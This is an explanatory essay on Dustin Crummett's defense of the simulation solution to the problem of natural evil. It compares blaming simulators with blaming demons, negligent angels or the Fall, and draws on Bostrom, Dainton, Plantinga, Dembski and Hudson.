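# Dustin Crummett's defense of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil

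## Natural evil, the simulation argument and the proposal Crummett defends

The problem of natural evil is to explain why a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering that seems to be nobody's fault, such as suffering from earthquakes, disease and predation. According to the simulation solution, we live in an artificial world, perhaps a computer simulation, and its makers are to blame for its earthquakes and diseases. Barry Dainton, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, proposed this solution. Dustin Crummett, then at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, defended it in "The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil", which the journal *Religious Studies* published online in January 2020 and in print in 2021.

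Crummett argues that the simulation solution is worth taking seriously. Religious thinkers have long blamed natural evil on other agents, chiefly demons and the first sinful humans. He argues that blaming the makers of a simulation is in some respects more plausible, and he describes four problems that the older accounts face and the simulation solution avoids. He does not argue that the solution is true or better than its rivals on balance, and he expressly declines to survey the objections to it.

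### Moral evil, natural evil and free will

Philosophers of religion distinguish moral evils, which created beings cause by acting wrongly, from natural evils, which do not come from any created being's wrongdoing. Murder is a moral evil, while a child's death from cancer looks like a clear case of natural evil. In *Natural Evil*, Dainton cites an estimate of around 80,000 deaths a year from childhood cancers. He also notes that humans have one copy of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty. An all-powerful designer could presumably have given children the same protection.

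A theodicy is a proposed reason why God might permit evil, offered as at least somewhat plausible. According to the free will theodicy, God permits moral evil because creatures' freedom, or goods that depend on it, are worth the risk. This fits the murder reasonably well. God could stop every murderer, but creatures whose bad choices never took effect would have much more limited freedom. In *If our reality is a video game, does that solve the problem of evil?* (2020), a popular version of his argument on the University of Liverpool's website, Dainton describes theists as holding that God generally does not interfere with free choices or their consequences. Nobody chose the cancer, however, so God could prevent it without overriding anyone's choice, and respect for freedom gives him no reason to permit it.

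A theist can look for a separate justification of natural evil, such as the value of a world with regular laws, or deny that apparently natural evils such as cancer are natural evils at all. Crummett coins the term "subsumption theodicy" for the second strategy. Its defenders treat apparently natural evils as results of wrongdoing by creatures, and therefore as moral evils, and then apply the free will theodicy to all evils. In the West, the most popular versions have blamed demons or humanity's Fall.

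Crummett gives two reasons why people find this view attractive. Some find the free will theodicy more convincing than the theodicies built specifically for natural evil, so they want it to explain as much as possible. Others have a direct, non-inferential sense that nature cannot be running as God designed it and that somebody else must have disordered it. To show how strong the attraction can be, Crummett cites Henry Morris, perhaps the most influential young-earth creationist of the twentieth century. Morris's main motive turned out to be theodicy, not the biblical literalism Crummett had expected. If Darwin was right, Morris reasoned, suffering and death came before human sin, and God must have used them to create.

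None of this is evidence that any particular culprit exists. Treating cancer as a moral evil like murder also doesn't help a reader who thinks the free will theodicy fails even for murder.

### Bostrom's argument

Believers in demons or the Fall can appeal to scripture and tradition, while those who posit makers of simulations can appeal to an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* The argument concerns the simulation hypothesis, which holds that we live in a computer simulation or, more loosely, in some artificial world.

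Bostrom starts from the idea of a "posthuman" civilization, one that has acquired most of the technology that the laws of physics allow. Such a civilization could run ancestor simulations, computer simulations of people at an earlier stage of history that are detailed enough for the simulated people to have minds. Computing power would hardly be an obstacle. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations a second, and at that speed simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take about a millionth of a second or less. Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the computer has to produce only what the simulated people would notice, rather than track every atom, and can fill in further detail when somebody looks.

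The next step is to count people. Let f be the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations. Then:

f = (fP × fI × N) / (fP × fI × N + 1)

- fP is the fraction of civilizations at our technological level that survive to become posthuman.
- fI is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations and have the resources to do so.
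- N is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

For each real history of a civilization like ours, there are on average fP × fI × N simulated histories. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the number of people per history cancels out, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman (fP = 0.01), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (fI = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million (N = 1,000,000). The product is 100, so f is 100/101, or about 99%. Nearly everyone lives in a simulation even though both fractions are small, because N is so large. For f to be low, one of the fractions has to be tiny. If fI were one in a hundred million, with the other numbers unchanged, the product would be 0.0001 and f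 would be about 0.01%.

To get from f, which is only a head count, to a claim about us, Bostrom uses a weak principle of indifference: if 99% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should be 99% confident that you live in one. He also assumes that simulated minds can be conscious. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, pointed out that someone who rejects this assumption can expect our descendants to run huge numbers of simulations and still deny that we are in one, because no one in those simulations would be conscious.

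Given these assumptions, either almost no civilizations reach the needed technology (fP is close to zero), or almost none of those that do run many ancestor simulations (fI is close to zero), or we probably live in a simulation. Bostrom's argument does not establish which of the three is true. People often cite him as having shown that we live in a simulation, and he has been correcting them for years. In *The Simulation Argument* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, he wrote that "we are probably not simulated". In the FAQ he assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability", tends to avoid giving a number, and says that one can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis.

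Crummett takes Bostrom to have shown at least that the simulation hypothesis is not crazy. That is enough to make its consequences for theology worth working out, even if the hypothesis is not highly probable.

### The simulation solution

Set out as a series of premises, the solution looks like this:

1. Our world is artificial, and its makers are created beings with free will.
2. The makers chose the settings that give our world its earthquakes, diseases and other apparently natural evils.
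3. In doing so they acted wrongly, out of malice, recklessness or indifference.
4. The apparently natural evils of our world are therefore moral evils.
5. God permits moral evil for the sake of creatures' freedom, or of goods that depend on it.
6. Base reality, the world that no simulator made and that God created directly, may for all we know contain no natural evil.

The makers might themselves live in a simulation run by someone else, who might also be simulated, but the chain has to end in base reality, which God made.

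I think most readers will look hardest at the first premise, but the third does as much of the work.

Dainton compares our diseases to the violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, where the fault lies with the designers. For the solution to work, the designers of our world must also be at fault. If they had a good excuse, no created being would have done wrong, and cancer would by definition be a natural evil again. Crummett describes how the designers could be reckless without being malicious. They may not have realized that the people in their program would be conscious and would really suffer, but they must still have known that there was some chance of it, and they went ahead.

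The sixth premise is needed because natural evil in base reality would raise the original problem again. Children with cancer there would be as hard to explain as children with cancer here. Crummett claims only that, for all we know, base reality may be free of natural evil. Dainton allows that a little might remain, perhaps because people need some hardship to develop character. He leaves open how a world so much like ours could contain so much less suffering. It might have the same laws but better starting conditions, or slightly different laws, or God might occasionally intervene.

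### Dainton, Johnson and the 20% figure

The solution first appeared in *Innocence Lost*, which Dainton wrote in October 2002 in response to a draft of Bostrom's paper. In a single paragraph, he suggests that the unpleasantness of our world may be due to the choices of "some future (not very moral) human" who set its parameters, and calls this an "unexpected boost" to the free will solution. He did not develop the idea at length until *Natural Evil* (2018), which *Religious Studies* printed in 2020.

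In between, David Kyle Johnson, a philosopher at King's College in Pennsylvania, was the first to discuss the solution in a peer-reviewed journal. His purpose was the opposite of Dainton's. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Johnson (2011) argues that many theists are committed to believing that we live in a simulation, and that this is a "very unpalatable position" for them.

Johnson lays out the reasoning in a series of blog posts. In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (2012), he lists three propositions he regards as jointly inconsistent: God exists, God designed the universe and its laws, and natural disasters are a direct product of those laws. Many theists admit they cannot resolve the conflict but say they know God exists, so there must be some resolution. Johnson grants them this for the sake of argument. He says that if you knew through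 an infallible psychic connection that your neighbour was incapable of murder, you could keep believing in his innocence without explaining away the evidence against him.

But if God certainly exists, and denying that disasters result from the laws of nature would contradict science, then we must reject the belief that God designed our universe. Someone else must have designed it, and Johnson considers computer programmers the most likely candidates.

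For that last step he needs the simulation hypothesis to be reasonably probable. Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part I*, repeats a common figure, writing that Bostrom argues for a probability of about 20%. On this argument, either we will one day create a simulated world or one of four things will stop us: technological limits, ethical scruples, lack of interest, or our own destruction. We cannot tell which of these five outcomes is most likely, so each gets 20%. If we ever do create simulated worlds, we almost certainly live in one.

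The attribution is half right, since the number seems to be Bostrom's but the five-way division is Johnson's. BioEdge's *I Might Be a Geek's Simulation, Says Transhumanist*, a report on John Tierney's 2007 *New York Times* column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, gives 20% as Bostrom's "gut feeling". When a reader challenged the division in the comments, Johnson defended it as his own reasoning. The reader rightly objected that the answer depends on how finely one divides the options. An equal split among Bostrom's three possibilities would give a third instead of a fifth. Johnson replies that the exact figure does not matter to him, and that 10% or 5% would do, so long as a simulation is more likely than other sceptical scenarios such as a lifelong dream.

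Dainton accepts that many theists will dislike the conclusion, at least initially. He thinks that whether they can learn to live with it depends on how much natural evil troubles them and what alternatives are available. He also says that for a convinced theist, natural evil is powerful evidence of a simulation. The philosopher Christophe Facal, however, argues that evil makes a simulation less likely. Crummett works mainly from Dainton's version because Johnson is not seriously interested in defending the solution.

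### What if computers cannot be conscious?

If no computer could ever have experiences, then we are not computer programs, and the simulation solution may seem to fail. Dainton takes this worry seriously, though he does not think computing power is the difficulty. He cites estimates of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second for a human brain, and the largest supercomputers now exceed 10^18. The hard question is whether any kind of computation produces consciousness, and philosophers disagree about the answer. Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts are organized, so silicon could support one as well as neurons do. John Searle tied consciousness to the biology of the brain. Substance dualists believe that the mind is immaterial.

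Dainton addresses one of his replies to people who are certain that God exists. He says that if the simulation solution explains natural evil far better than anything else, these people have a reason to reconsider their doubts about conscious machines. This is fair, but the strength of that reason depends on how well the claim that the alternatives are worse is supported.

His other reply is that an artificial world need not contain computed minds, so accepting it does not require anyone to change their view of computers. In what he calls a Type-1 simulation, the machine generates both the surroundings and the people. In a Type-2 simulation, the people have ordinary biological brains, and a machine wired to those brains supplies their experiences, as in *The Matrix*. Dainton mentions Jan Scheuermann, a quadriplegic woman who flew a fighter jet in a simulator by thought alone, through probes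 in her motor cortex. This is far from a complete artificial world, but it shows that brains can already be connected to machines. Even a dualist could accept a Type-2 world, since dualists agree that what happens in the brain affects what the soul perceives.

A Type-3 simulation is a physical place that somebody built, like the enormous set in *The Truman Show*, except that everyone inside might be as ignorant as Truman. It could be a full-sized planet or a drastically miniaturized one. Its inhabitants have real bodies and brains, so the question about computers does not arise. Any of the three types would work for theodicy, because in each case created beings chose the conditions under which others suffer.

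They are not equally well supported, though. Bostrom's formula counts computed histories, and a rich civilization could produce millions of these with a tiny share of its resources. We have no comparable basis for estimating how many planets such a civilization would build. Bostrom says in the FAQ that one could construct a parallel argument for Truman-style worlds, but would have to check its empirical assumptions separately. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton did attempt an estimate for wired brains by counting days of experience. Six billion people lived through roughly two trillion person-days in 2002, so if later generations spend two trillion days on holiday in convincing simulations of that year, the odds that a given day of 2002 is real are about even. The arithmetic is sound, but the number of days people would spend in such simulations is a guess.

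Crummett mainly has Type-1 simulations in mind. He sees no difficulty in simulated people being conscious, and he thinks the case for a high probability, not just a possibility, is strongest for the kind Bostrom describes. He keeps the wired brains and the built worlds as options for readers who disagree with him about machine consciousness.

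## Simulators compared with demons as the cause of natural evil

Christians attributed natural evil to demons long before anyone attributed it to simulators, and Crummett calls their view the diabolical theodicy. Its defenders hold that Satan and other fallen angels cause earthquakes, disease and predation, which are therefore moral evils. Some of the early church fathers accepted this view. C. S. Lewis used it in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) to explain the suffering of animals, which began long before humans existed to sin. He thought it reasonable to suppose that some powerful created being had already been corrupting the material universe, or at least the Earth. The theologian Gregory Boyd argues that the cruelty of nature makes perfect sense if rebel spirits are abusing an authority over creation that God gave them, and is very hard to explain otherwise.

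The philosopher Alvin Plantinga brought the idea that demons cause natural evil into analytic philosophy in the 1970s. He first used it to show that God's existence is logically compatible with natural evil, which required only a consistent story, even an unlikely one. He has since argued that the story is true, and he says that most objections to it amount to amused contempt rather than argument. Because Plantinga now presents the story as true, Crummett thinks it is fair to ask how plausible it is.

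### Where demons would have to act

Dainton thinks the demon explanation is not at all plausible. Augustine could reasonably suspect a spirit behind an earthquake because he had no better explanation. We know that earthquakes come from movements of the Earth's crust, hurricanes from circulating air and ocean water, and cancers from genetic malfunctions, so we don't need demons to explain them. The simulation solution is compatible with these explanations. If the makers of our world simulated a planet with a moving crust, the crust's movement causes the earthquakes, and the makers don't have to intervene.

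Crummett agrees that the success of science would be a devastating objection if demons had to push the tectonic plates themselves. But Plantinga does not claim this. He quotes with approval Bruno Webb, who wrote in 1941 that earthquakes and thunderstorms have purely natural causes. Webb thought these causes are as they are because of a "deep-set disorder in the heart of nature", which fallen spirits introduced while the world was forming. An engineer who designs a faulty boiler is to blame when it explodes, even though physics fully explains the explosion. Webb's demons and Dainton's programmers are to blame for earthquakes in the same way, so Dainton cannot use the success of science to reject demons while accepting simulators.

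The rebuttal works for Webb's view, but some believers in demons make claims that Webb doesn't. Brian Cutter and Philip Swenson (2025), in *The Omission Theodicy*, distinguish demons who deform the basic structure of the universe from demons who cause disasters directly or steer evolution towards bad outcomes. Plantinga suggested in 2011 that Satan's minions had steered evolution towards predation and pain. Lewis guessed that Satan gave animals an excessive sexual impulse so that there would always be more prey to torment. Natural selection explains both the predators and the sexual impulse without demons, so Dainton's criticism still applies to these claims.

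### The precision problem

Crummett has his own objection to Webb's version. Webb describes the work of the fallen spirits as mingled with that of good ones, and Crummett asks what kind of universe such a contest would leave behind. David Hume had already remarked that the uniformity of nature shows no sign of a fight between a good power and a bad one. Crummett strengthens the point with modern physics, and calls the result the precision problem:

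1. Angels and demons struggled over the laws of nature, and neither side won outright.
2. Both sides wanted a world very different from ours. The angels wanted one without natural evil, and the demons wanted one with far more of it.
3. Sets of laws that permit life are rare, and they differ greatly from one another.
4. An indecisive struggle would therefore be very unlikely to produce laws that permit life and that neither side had aimed at.
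5. Our laws permit life, so they are not what we should expect from such a struggle.

The third premise rests on what physicists and philosophers call fine-tuning. If you change one constant of nature slightly and keep everything else fixed, life often becomes impossible. Crummett cites Robin Collins's estimate that if gravity had been stronger or weaker by one part in 10^60, the universe would have either collapsed before life could evolve or flown apart before galaxies could form. Crummett allows that other possible universes might contain life, but to get from ours to one of them you would have to change many constants at once, or the laws themselves.

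He illustrates this with a radio that has twelve tuning dials, each with a hundred settings. That makes 100^12, or 10^24, combinations, of which perhaps five pick up a broadcast and the rest give static. Getting from one broadcast to another requires large changes to nearly all the dials. Suppose two people want different stations and fight over the radio, each undoing the other's work. One of them might win, or they might end up with static, but they would almost certainly not end up with a third station. At five in 10^24, someone trying a million random combinations every second would need about six billion years, on average, to find any broadcast.

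The analogy also works if the dials aren't turned at random, as they wouldn't be in a real fight over a radio. Suppose you and I fight, and each dial ends up where one of us wanted it. Then at least six of the twelve dials match your station, or at least six match mine. Any third station differs from both of ours on nearly all the dials, so the mixture can't be a third station.

The weak point is the assumption that angels and demons would fight this blindly. Demons who want victims have as much use for a living world as angels do, and both might prefer a world shaped by the other side to one without life. Crummett mentions a possible truce in which the two sides agree on a world with some evil but not too much. He calls such suggestions just-so stories and says that each added detail makes the theodicy less probable. *The deal at the dawn of time* does offer a theodicy of this kind, explaining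 both natural and moral evil by a bargain at the beginning of the world. However, it doesn't appeal to the overriding importance of free will, so it doesn't help someone who wants to extend the free will theodicy to earthquakes.

The argument also assumes that fine-tuning is real, which some physicists, such as Victor Stenger, have disputed. Crummett believes it is real but does not defend the claim. He notes that anyone who accepts fine-tuning will face the problem, including the many theists who use it as evidence for God. He also points out that if no life-permitting universe could be much less dangerous than ours, that would largely explain natural evil without demons or simulators.

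### Demons who changed only the Earth, or had it to themselves

Crummett doubts that it helps to suppose the demons left the laws of nature alone and interfered only with the Earth as it formed. Under the actual laws, a planet that supports life probably has to have natural disasters too. The plate movements that cause earthquakes also help keep temperatures stable, and he finds it unimaginable that evolution could produce only animals that are immune to disease, disasters and ageing. Even if a safe planet were possible, any habitable planet depends on many conditions, including the size and distance of its star and moon and the composition of its atmosphere and oceans. A struggle over these conditions would probably make the planet uninhabitable. We also find no traces of such a struggle, such as sudden swings in the Earth's temperature with no natural explanation.

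A believer in demons could drop the idea of a struggle and say that the demons had complete control. This removes the difficulty about precision, but it becomes hard to see why the world isn't worse, since malicious beings could surely then have done more harm. A defender can invent reasons for their restraint, but this again makes the hypothesis less probable.

The simulation solution has neither difficulty. On this view, our world is orderly because the simulators made the world they intended, and it contains both good and evil perhaps because they were indifferent to our welfare. However, the explanation of order relies on the simulators having a single plan, not on their being programmers, so any lone creator would have the same advantage.

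In *Ontotheology as Antidote for Idolatry*, a series of lectures at St Andrews, the Princeton philosopher Mark Johnston (2019) argued for such a creator. He raised something close to the precision problem against Zoroastrianism, asking why its equal and opposed powers of good and evil would not cancel each other out and create nothing. He accepts that there is evidence of fine-tuning but calls the tuning "inept or malign or, at best, utterly opaque", and concludes that whoever did it was not God. *How Did Evil Come into the World?* (Johnston 2023) develops this into a full theodicy. God created immaterial spirits, which Johnston calls archons, and one of them sinfully made the material universe, including our bodies. God supplied our souls. As Cutter and Swenson note, this avoids the precision problem because a single archon had full control.

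Johnston's lectures suggest an answer to Crummett's other question, why the world is no worse. He describes those who knowingly choose evil as selfish and wanting to use others, and says that the harsh side of the material world helps to keep others in bondage. A selfish archon need not want as much suffering as possible, and may want its subjects alive. Such an archon resembles the simulators, who also put their own purposes first.

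James Sterba (2023), in *Forty Contributors*, objects that God should have restrained the archon. Johnston compares God to parents who reasonably let their sixteen-year-old buy a baseball bat, with which he later beats a schoolmate. Sterba replies that God is more like parents who stand beside their son as he raises the bat. This is a serious objection, but God could restrain the programmers too, so it gives no reason to prefer them to the archon as the cause of natural evil.

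### Theists who reject demons of this kind

Crummett's second objection, the diabolical problem, is that many people have reason to deny that there are demons with the powers and history the theodicy requires. Plantinga and Lewis both suggest that opposition comes mainly from a modern distaste for the supernatural. If so, it would carry little weight here, since theists already believe in something supernatural. Crummett answers with examples of opposition from religious people:

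- A prominent Jewish tradition treats Satan as a kind of prosecuting attorney who tests people on God's behalf. In the Book of Job he proposes torments, God permits them, and Satan apparently obeys the order not to kill Job.
- In the Quran, Satan falls when he refuses to bow before Adam. If his rebellion began only then, he can hardly be to blame for the suffering of animals that lived before there were humans.
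- Shandon Guthrie, who writes within a fairly traditional Christian framework, argues that demons would need powers too close to the miraculous.
- Liberal believers may read scriptural references to demons as metaphor, superstition or the influence of Zoroastrianism, and think them too little evidence for such an elaborate claim.

An obvious objection is that far more people reject the idea that we live in an artificial world than reject the existence of demons. Crummett concedes this. He claims only that the simulation solution compares better with the diabolical theodicy than it would if it alone required a controversial belief, not that simulators are more likely than demons.

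Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theist gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of 5% and the existence of demons of the right kind 10%. The demons are then twice as likely as the simulation, but they would be twenty times as likely if their existence were certain. For a theist who is 95% sure of the demons, they are nineteen times as likely, so doubt about them barely helps the simulation hypothesis. How much the diabolical problem matters therefore depends on what a person already believes. Crummett adds that Bostrom's argument gives the simulation hypothesis some independent support.

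### Angels and aliens who did nothing

Cutter and Swenson adopt Crummett's term "subsumption theodicy" and his precision problem, but they reject an assumption he shares with his opponents, that apparently natural evils count as moral evils only if creatures caused them. They think it is enough that creatures could have prevented the evils and were at fault for not doing so, as when negligent parents let a child come to harm.

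In their main story, God appoints angels to tend the Earth like gardeners. The angels are supposed to suppress the worst mutations, restrain breeding, perhaps arrange for prey to feel no pain, and rescue animals from forest fires. They abandon the job, and evolution takes its usual course. In another version, the culprits are aliens who have never suffered as we do. They discover pain in the laboratory, realize that life elsewhere could evolve to feel it, and draw up an expensive plan to prevent this. The plan's supporters lose the political argument, so the aliens don't help the Earth, although they could have reached it.

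Neither story involves interference with the laws of nature, so neither has a precision problem or conflicts with the science of earthquakes. Cutter and Swenson also argue that deforming the laws would have made little difference. In times of plenty animals multiply until food runs short again, and those that breed less leave fewer descendants. This happens whatever the strength of the weak nuclear force, so better physical laws would not have prevented it, though better management might have. If the demons' real fault was failing to manage evolution, the claim that they deformed the universe adds nothing to the explanation.

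One of their examples comes from Richard Dawkins. Among elephant seals, a few males monopolize the females, while the other 96% of males eat half the population's food and mostly wait for a chance to replace the dominant males. A species with fewer males would waste less, but natural selection works against it, so no demon is needed to explain the waste. In a population of ten males, ninety females and 180 pups, every pup has one father and one mother, so the males average eighteen pups each and the females two. A parent who produces a son can then expect nine times as many grandchildren from him as from a daughter. Genes for producing sons therefore spread until the numbers are about equal again.

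This argument also raises a problem for the simulation solution. The makers of our world remain at fault, since they could have managed its evolution or not started it. But if scarcity arises under almost any physics, creatures that evolved in base reality would have starved too, unless someone managed their evolution. Dainton suggests that different laws or better starting conditions could make base reality gentler than our world, but both suggestions look less promising if this is right. God might have to intervene more than occasionally. Cutter and Swenson have the same problem with their aliens. They suggest that the aliens' evolution may have happened to go well, or that God guided it or created the aliens directly.

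They think that angels are a smaller addition to theism than simulators, because every major theistic tradition includes belief in powerful created spirits. Ortlund, in *Angelic Fall Theodicy in Dialogue with Tolkien, Augustine, and Aquinas*, discusses one basis for this in Thomas Aquinas, who taught that angels rule all bodily creatures. The diabolical problem remains, however, because angels can be blamed for negligence only if they could have done what they failed to do, and that requires roughly the powers that Guthrie thinks demons cannot have. The Quranic chronology is also a difficulty if Satan was the negligent angel. Aliens avoid both problems but have no support from tradition.

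### Rebels with good intentions

*In defence of rebel angel theodicy* (*Religious Studies*, 2024) offers a different defense of the diabolical theodicy against Crummett's objections. It proposes that God left the course of evolution to angels, some of whom disobeyed. The rebels chose among futures that quantum indeterminacy left open, without changing the laws of nature. A minute difference in a distant comet's position, for example, could decide whether an asteroid hit the Earth millions of years later. Since the angels didn't fight over the physical constants, the precision problem doesn't arise. The rebels also weren't malicious, which explains why the world isn't worse. They thought a dramatic history would bring God more glory than an innocent paradise, and were willing to sacrifice individuals for it.

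According to the article, the rebels at first acted rationally and even righteously, since creatures have no obligation to obey God. But then the suffering they caused did not come from wrongdoing, and by the usual definition it is natural evil. The article describes how the rebels could have become wicked later, by repeatedly spoiling God's plans so that he would have more to overcome. Only the suffering that resulted from those later choices would clearly count as moral evil. The simulation solution likewise needs simulators who did wrong.

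The article also gives a reason not to treat these theodicies only as competitors. Suppose that, if God exists, there is a 10% chance that negligent angels are to blame, a 5% chance that rebel angels are, and a 5% chance that simulators are, with no overlap. Suppose also that each hypothesis predicts the evils we see as well as naturalism (the view that nothing supernatural exists) does. Then those evils are at least 20% as likely if God exists as on naturalism, so they reduce the odds of theism against naturalism by at most a factor of five. An improbable theodicy can therefore be useful without being the best one, provided that it predicts the evils.

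### Who suffers

Cutter and Swenson think the best evidence for naturalism is how suffering is distributed, apparently without regard to what people deserve or need, so a rival explanation has to predict that distribution as well as the suffering itself. They compare three powerful governments. Under a good one, suffering falls mainly on criminals, as punishment. Under an evil one, it falls mainly on the disloyal. Under a negligent one, it depends on who happens to live near a fault line or carry a harmful gene. Our world looks like the one under negligent government, as it should if our guardians abandoned their posts. If demons were actively causing harm, we should see more of a pattern, with the people they hate suffering more.

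Cutter and Swenson do not say whether simulators should have left a pattern. Simulators who set up the laws, started the program and took no interest in who got hurt would produce the same haphazard distribution of harm as negligent angels. Crummett already suggests that the simulators may have been indifferent, and if they were, the simulation solution predicts the evidence as well as the negligent-angel hypothesis does. The rebel-angel hypothesis may predict it equally well, since those angels care about humanity as a whole and not about individuals.

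But Crummett also allows for malicious makers, who might choose their victims. Others might run simulations for entertainment and arrange disasters around the characters they found most interesting. So the general simulation solution predicts an indifferent distribution less strongly than the version with indifferent makers. A defender can adopt that version, but it is more specific and so less probable to begin with. Cutter and Swenson face a similar problem, because Christian tradition describes fallen angels as tempting, possessing and sickening people, not just neglecting them. They reply that a government can be to blame for an epidemic because it never developed a vaccine, even if a few of its agents also infected people on purpose.

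## Simulators compared with the Fall of humanity as the cause of natural evil

In the biblical story of the Fall, Adam and Eve eat fruit God has forbidden, and God curses the ground and expels them from the Garden of Eden. Christians long took the story to explain why the world contains disease, disasters and death. Dembski (2007) writes in *Christian Theodicy in Light of Genesis and Modern Science* that tracing all evil to human sin was once a normal part of a Christian worldview, but that mainstream theologians now find the idea preposterous.

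Crummett's broad version of the Fall theodicy requires only that humans fell away from a right relationship with God, and that those responsible are rightly to blame for apparently natural evils. It doesn't require a literal first couple, which might conflict with the scientific evidence. The sinners could have been a group of early humans or, in some sense, all of us. Dainton doesn't discuss the Fall, but Crummett thinks it deserves consideration. Its modern versions are odd, but defenders of the simulation solution can't object to them on that ground, since their own view blames computer programmers for earthquakes.

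### Animals that suffered before there were humans

Animals suffered for several hundred million years before the first humans appeared, so human sin apparently cannot have caused this suffering. Crummett calls this the historical problem. Young-earth creationists such as Henry Morris avoid it by rejecting the scientific dates, which Crummett does not consider a viable option. Another response is to deny that animals suffer in any way that matters, as followers of Descartes did when they described animals as machines. In *The Omission Theodicy*, Cutter and Swenson dismiss this as implausible.

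A more modest theodicy uses the Fall to explain only the harm that natural evils do to humans. Wierenga's review of the philosopher Hud Hudson's 2014 book *The Fall and Hypertime* summarizes a story of this kind by Peter van Inwagen. God guided evolution until there was a small community of human ancestors, then gave them reason and free will. They could protect one another from disasters and disease until they turned away from God and lost that ability. This story fits the scientific dates because it allows for earthquakes before the Fall, but it doesn't explain the suffering of earlier animals, for which van Inwagen defends God on different grounds.

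Anyone who attributes all natural evil to the Fall must therefore either deny that the prehistoric animals existed or show how later sin could be to blame for their suffering.

### A world that only looks old

Philip Henry Gosse, a naturalist and Fellow of the Royal Society, argued in *Omphalos* (1857) that God could have created the world recently, with signs of a past it never had. He reasoned that living things develop in cycles, such as from hen to egg to hen, so the first of a kind would bear marks of earlier stages at whatever stage God created it. A newly created tree would have growth rings, and a newly created man would have a navel (*omphalos* in Greek), although he never had a mother.

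Gosse thought this was certain for plants and animals. He suggested, only as a possibility, that it was also true of the whole planet. God could have conceived the Earth's entire history and created the Earth partway through it. Gosse wrote that if God had done so in 1857, the new world would have contained half-built houses, half-worn clothes and skeletons in the desert. Likewise, God could have created fossils of animals that never lived.

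Gosse denied that this made God a deceiver, since nobody would say that God put rings in the first tree to fool us. The philosopher Michael Murray replies that a typical man has a navel but typical sandstone has no fossils, so God could have made sandstone without filling the rocks of Medicine Rocks State Park in Montana with them. Gosse correctly pointed out that a navel, like a fossil, is a record of a separate creature, in this case the mother, but this doesn't explain why the rocks needed any such record.

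Crummett thinks Gosse's position is even worse than Murray suggests, because so many independent kinds of evidence agree. Genetic comparisons give a family tree of species, and fossils lie in the rocks in about the order we would expect from that tree. Mutation rates indicate roughly how long evolution would take, and geology and cosmology allow enough time for it. God would seem to have no reason to coordinate all this unless he wanted the world to look old.

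Gosse has a partial answer. If God copied everything from one complete imagined history, the different records would agree automatically. But this doesn't explain why God started in the middle of that history. Gosse's rule about cycles doesn't explain it either, since he admitted that he couldn't show the planet's history to be a cycle. His proposal removes prehistoric suffering, but only by having God mislead everyone who studies fossils carefully.

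### Real suffering blamed on later sin

Dembski accepts the scientific history but argues that human sin is still responsible for the natural evil in it. He uses Newcomb's paradox, in which a being with perfect foreknowledge puts a million dollars in a white box today if you are going to take only that box tomorrow. If you are also going to take a black box, which contains a thousand dollars, the being leaves the white box empty. The contents of the white box today therefore depend on your choice tomorrow. Dembski argues that God similarly foresaw that humans would sin and disordered the world in advance.

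The first humans had to be innocent before they sinned, and a dangerous world might have pushed them into sin. Dembski therefore describes the Garden of Eden as a safe haven where Adam and Eve did not notice the evils outside. He allows that they may have evolved from other primates outside the Garden, provided that God made them moral agents only when they entered it.

According to Dembski, God disordered the world partly for the sake of justice but, more importantly, to show us the gravity of sin so that we would accept redemption. Dembski compares humans to arsonists who will never reform if somebody always puts out their fires at once.

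Crummett, citing the philosopher William Hasker, notes that this apparently requires middle knowledge, which is knowledge of what free creatures would choose in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. Ordinary foreknowledge doesn't seem to be enough, because God could foresee the actual Fall only as part of a history, earthquakes included, that he had already chosen. Before choosing that history, he would have to know what humans would do if he created it, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could know this about free choices.

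His more important objection is that the suffering fails both as a punishment and as a lesson. It strikes babies and animals at least as often as wrongdoers, and the lesson is very hard to see. Most people who ever lived knew nothing about the ages before humanity, and those who do know nearly always conclude that humans cannot be to blame, because the suffering came first. The lesson would have been much clearer if the Earth had been peaceful for hundreds of millions of years and had become extremely violent soon after humans arrived.

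Dembski could reply that today's earthquakes can bring people to their senses even if they have never heard of dinosaurs. But then God could have started the earthquakes when humans left the garden, and the earlier suffering was unnecessary. Foreknowledge explains how God could act in advance but doesn't give him a reason to do so. In one of his comparisons, Dembski describes someone who foresees a crime and prepares a means of rehabilitation to use once the crime takes place. The dinosaurs' suffering doesn't fit this comparison, because it was over tens of millions of years before the Fall.

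He also criticizes a fellow Christian, Mark Whorton, for claiming that God makes people suffer for a future purpose. He says that God is merely using us unless we have brought the suffering on ourselves. Prehistoric animals did not bring their suffering on themselves, so the same criticism seems to apply to his own view, unless the objection is only to using humans.

Hudson's book describes a stranger possibility, in which both Eden and the dinosaurs were real. It starts from the growing block theory of time, on which the past and present are real but the future is not, and reality is a four-dimensional block that gains a new slice at every moment. If God replaced the old slices with different ones, the past would no longer be what it used to be. "Used to be" here refers to a second dimension of time, hypertime, in which one version of the block comes before another. It cannot refer to ordinary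 time, because the ordinary past contains only what is in the block now.

The drafts of a novel work in much the same way. Suppose the heroine grows up in Paris in the first draft, and the novelist then rewrites the opening so that she grows up in Rome. In the second draft, she does not live in Paris on any date in the story. But earlier on the novelist's calendar, there was a draft in which she did. The dates in the story correspond to ordinary time, and the novelist's calendar corresponds to hypertime.

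In Hudson's story, God first created a block in which the events of Genesis took place. When Adam and Eve left the garden, he destroyed all of the block except the region they occupied, and set that region into a new block with a past of several billion years. This past included the dinosaurs and evolutionary ancestors for Adam and Eve. Wierenga quotes Hudson as saying that there never was such a garden, but "there hyperwas". Wierenga doubts that this will satisfy biblical literalists, who believe that the garden belongs to our past.

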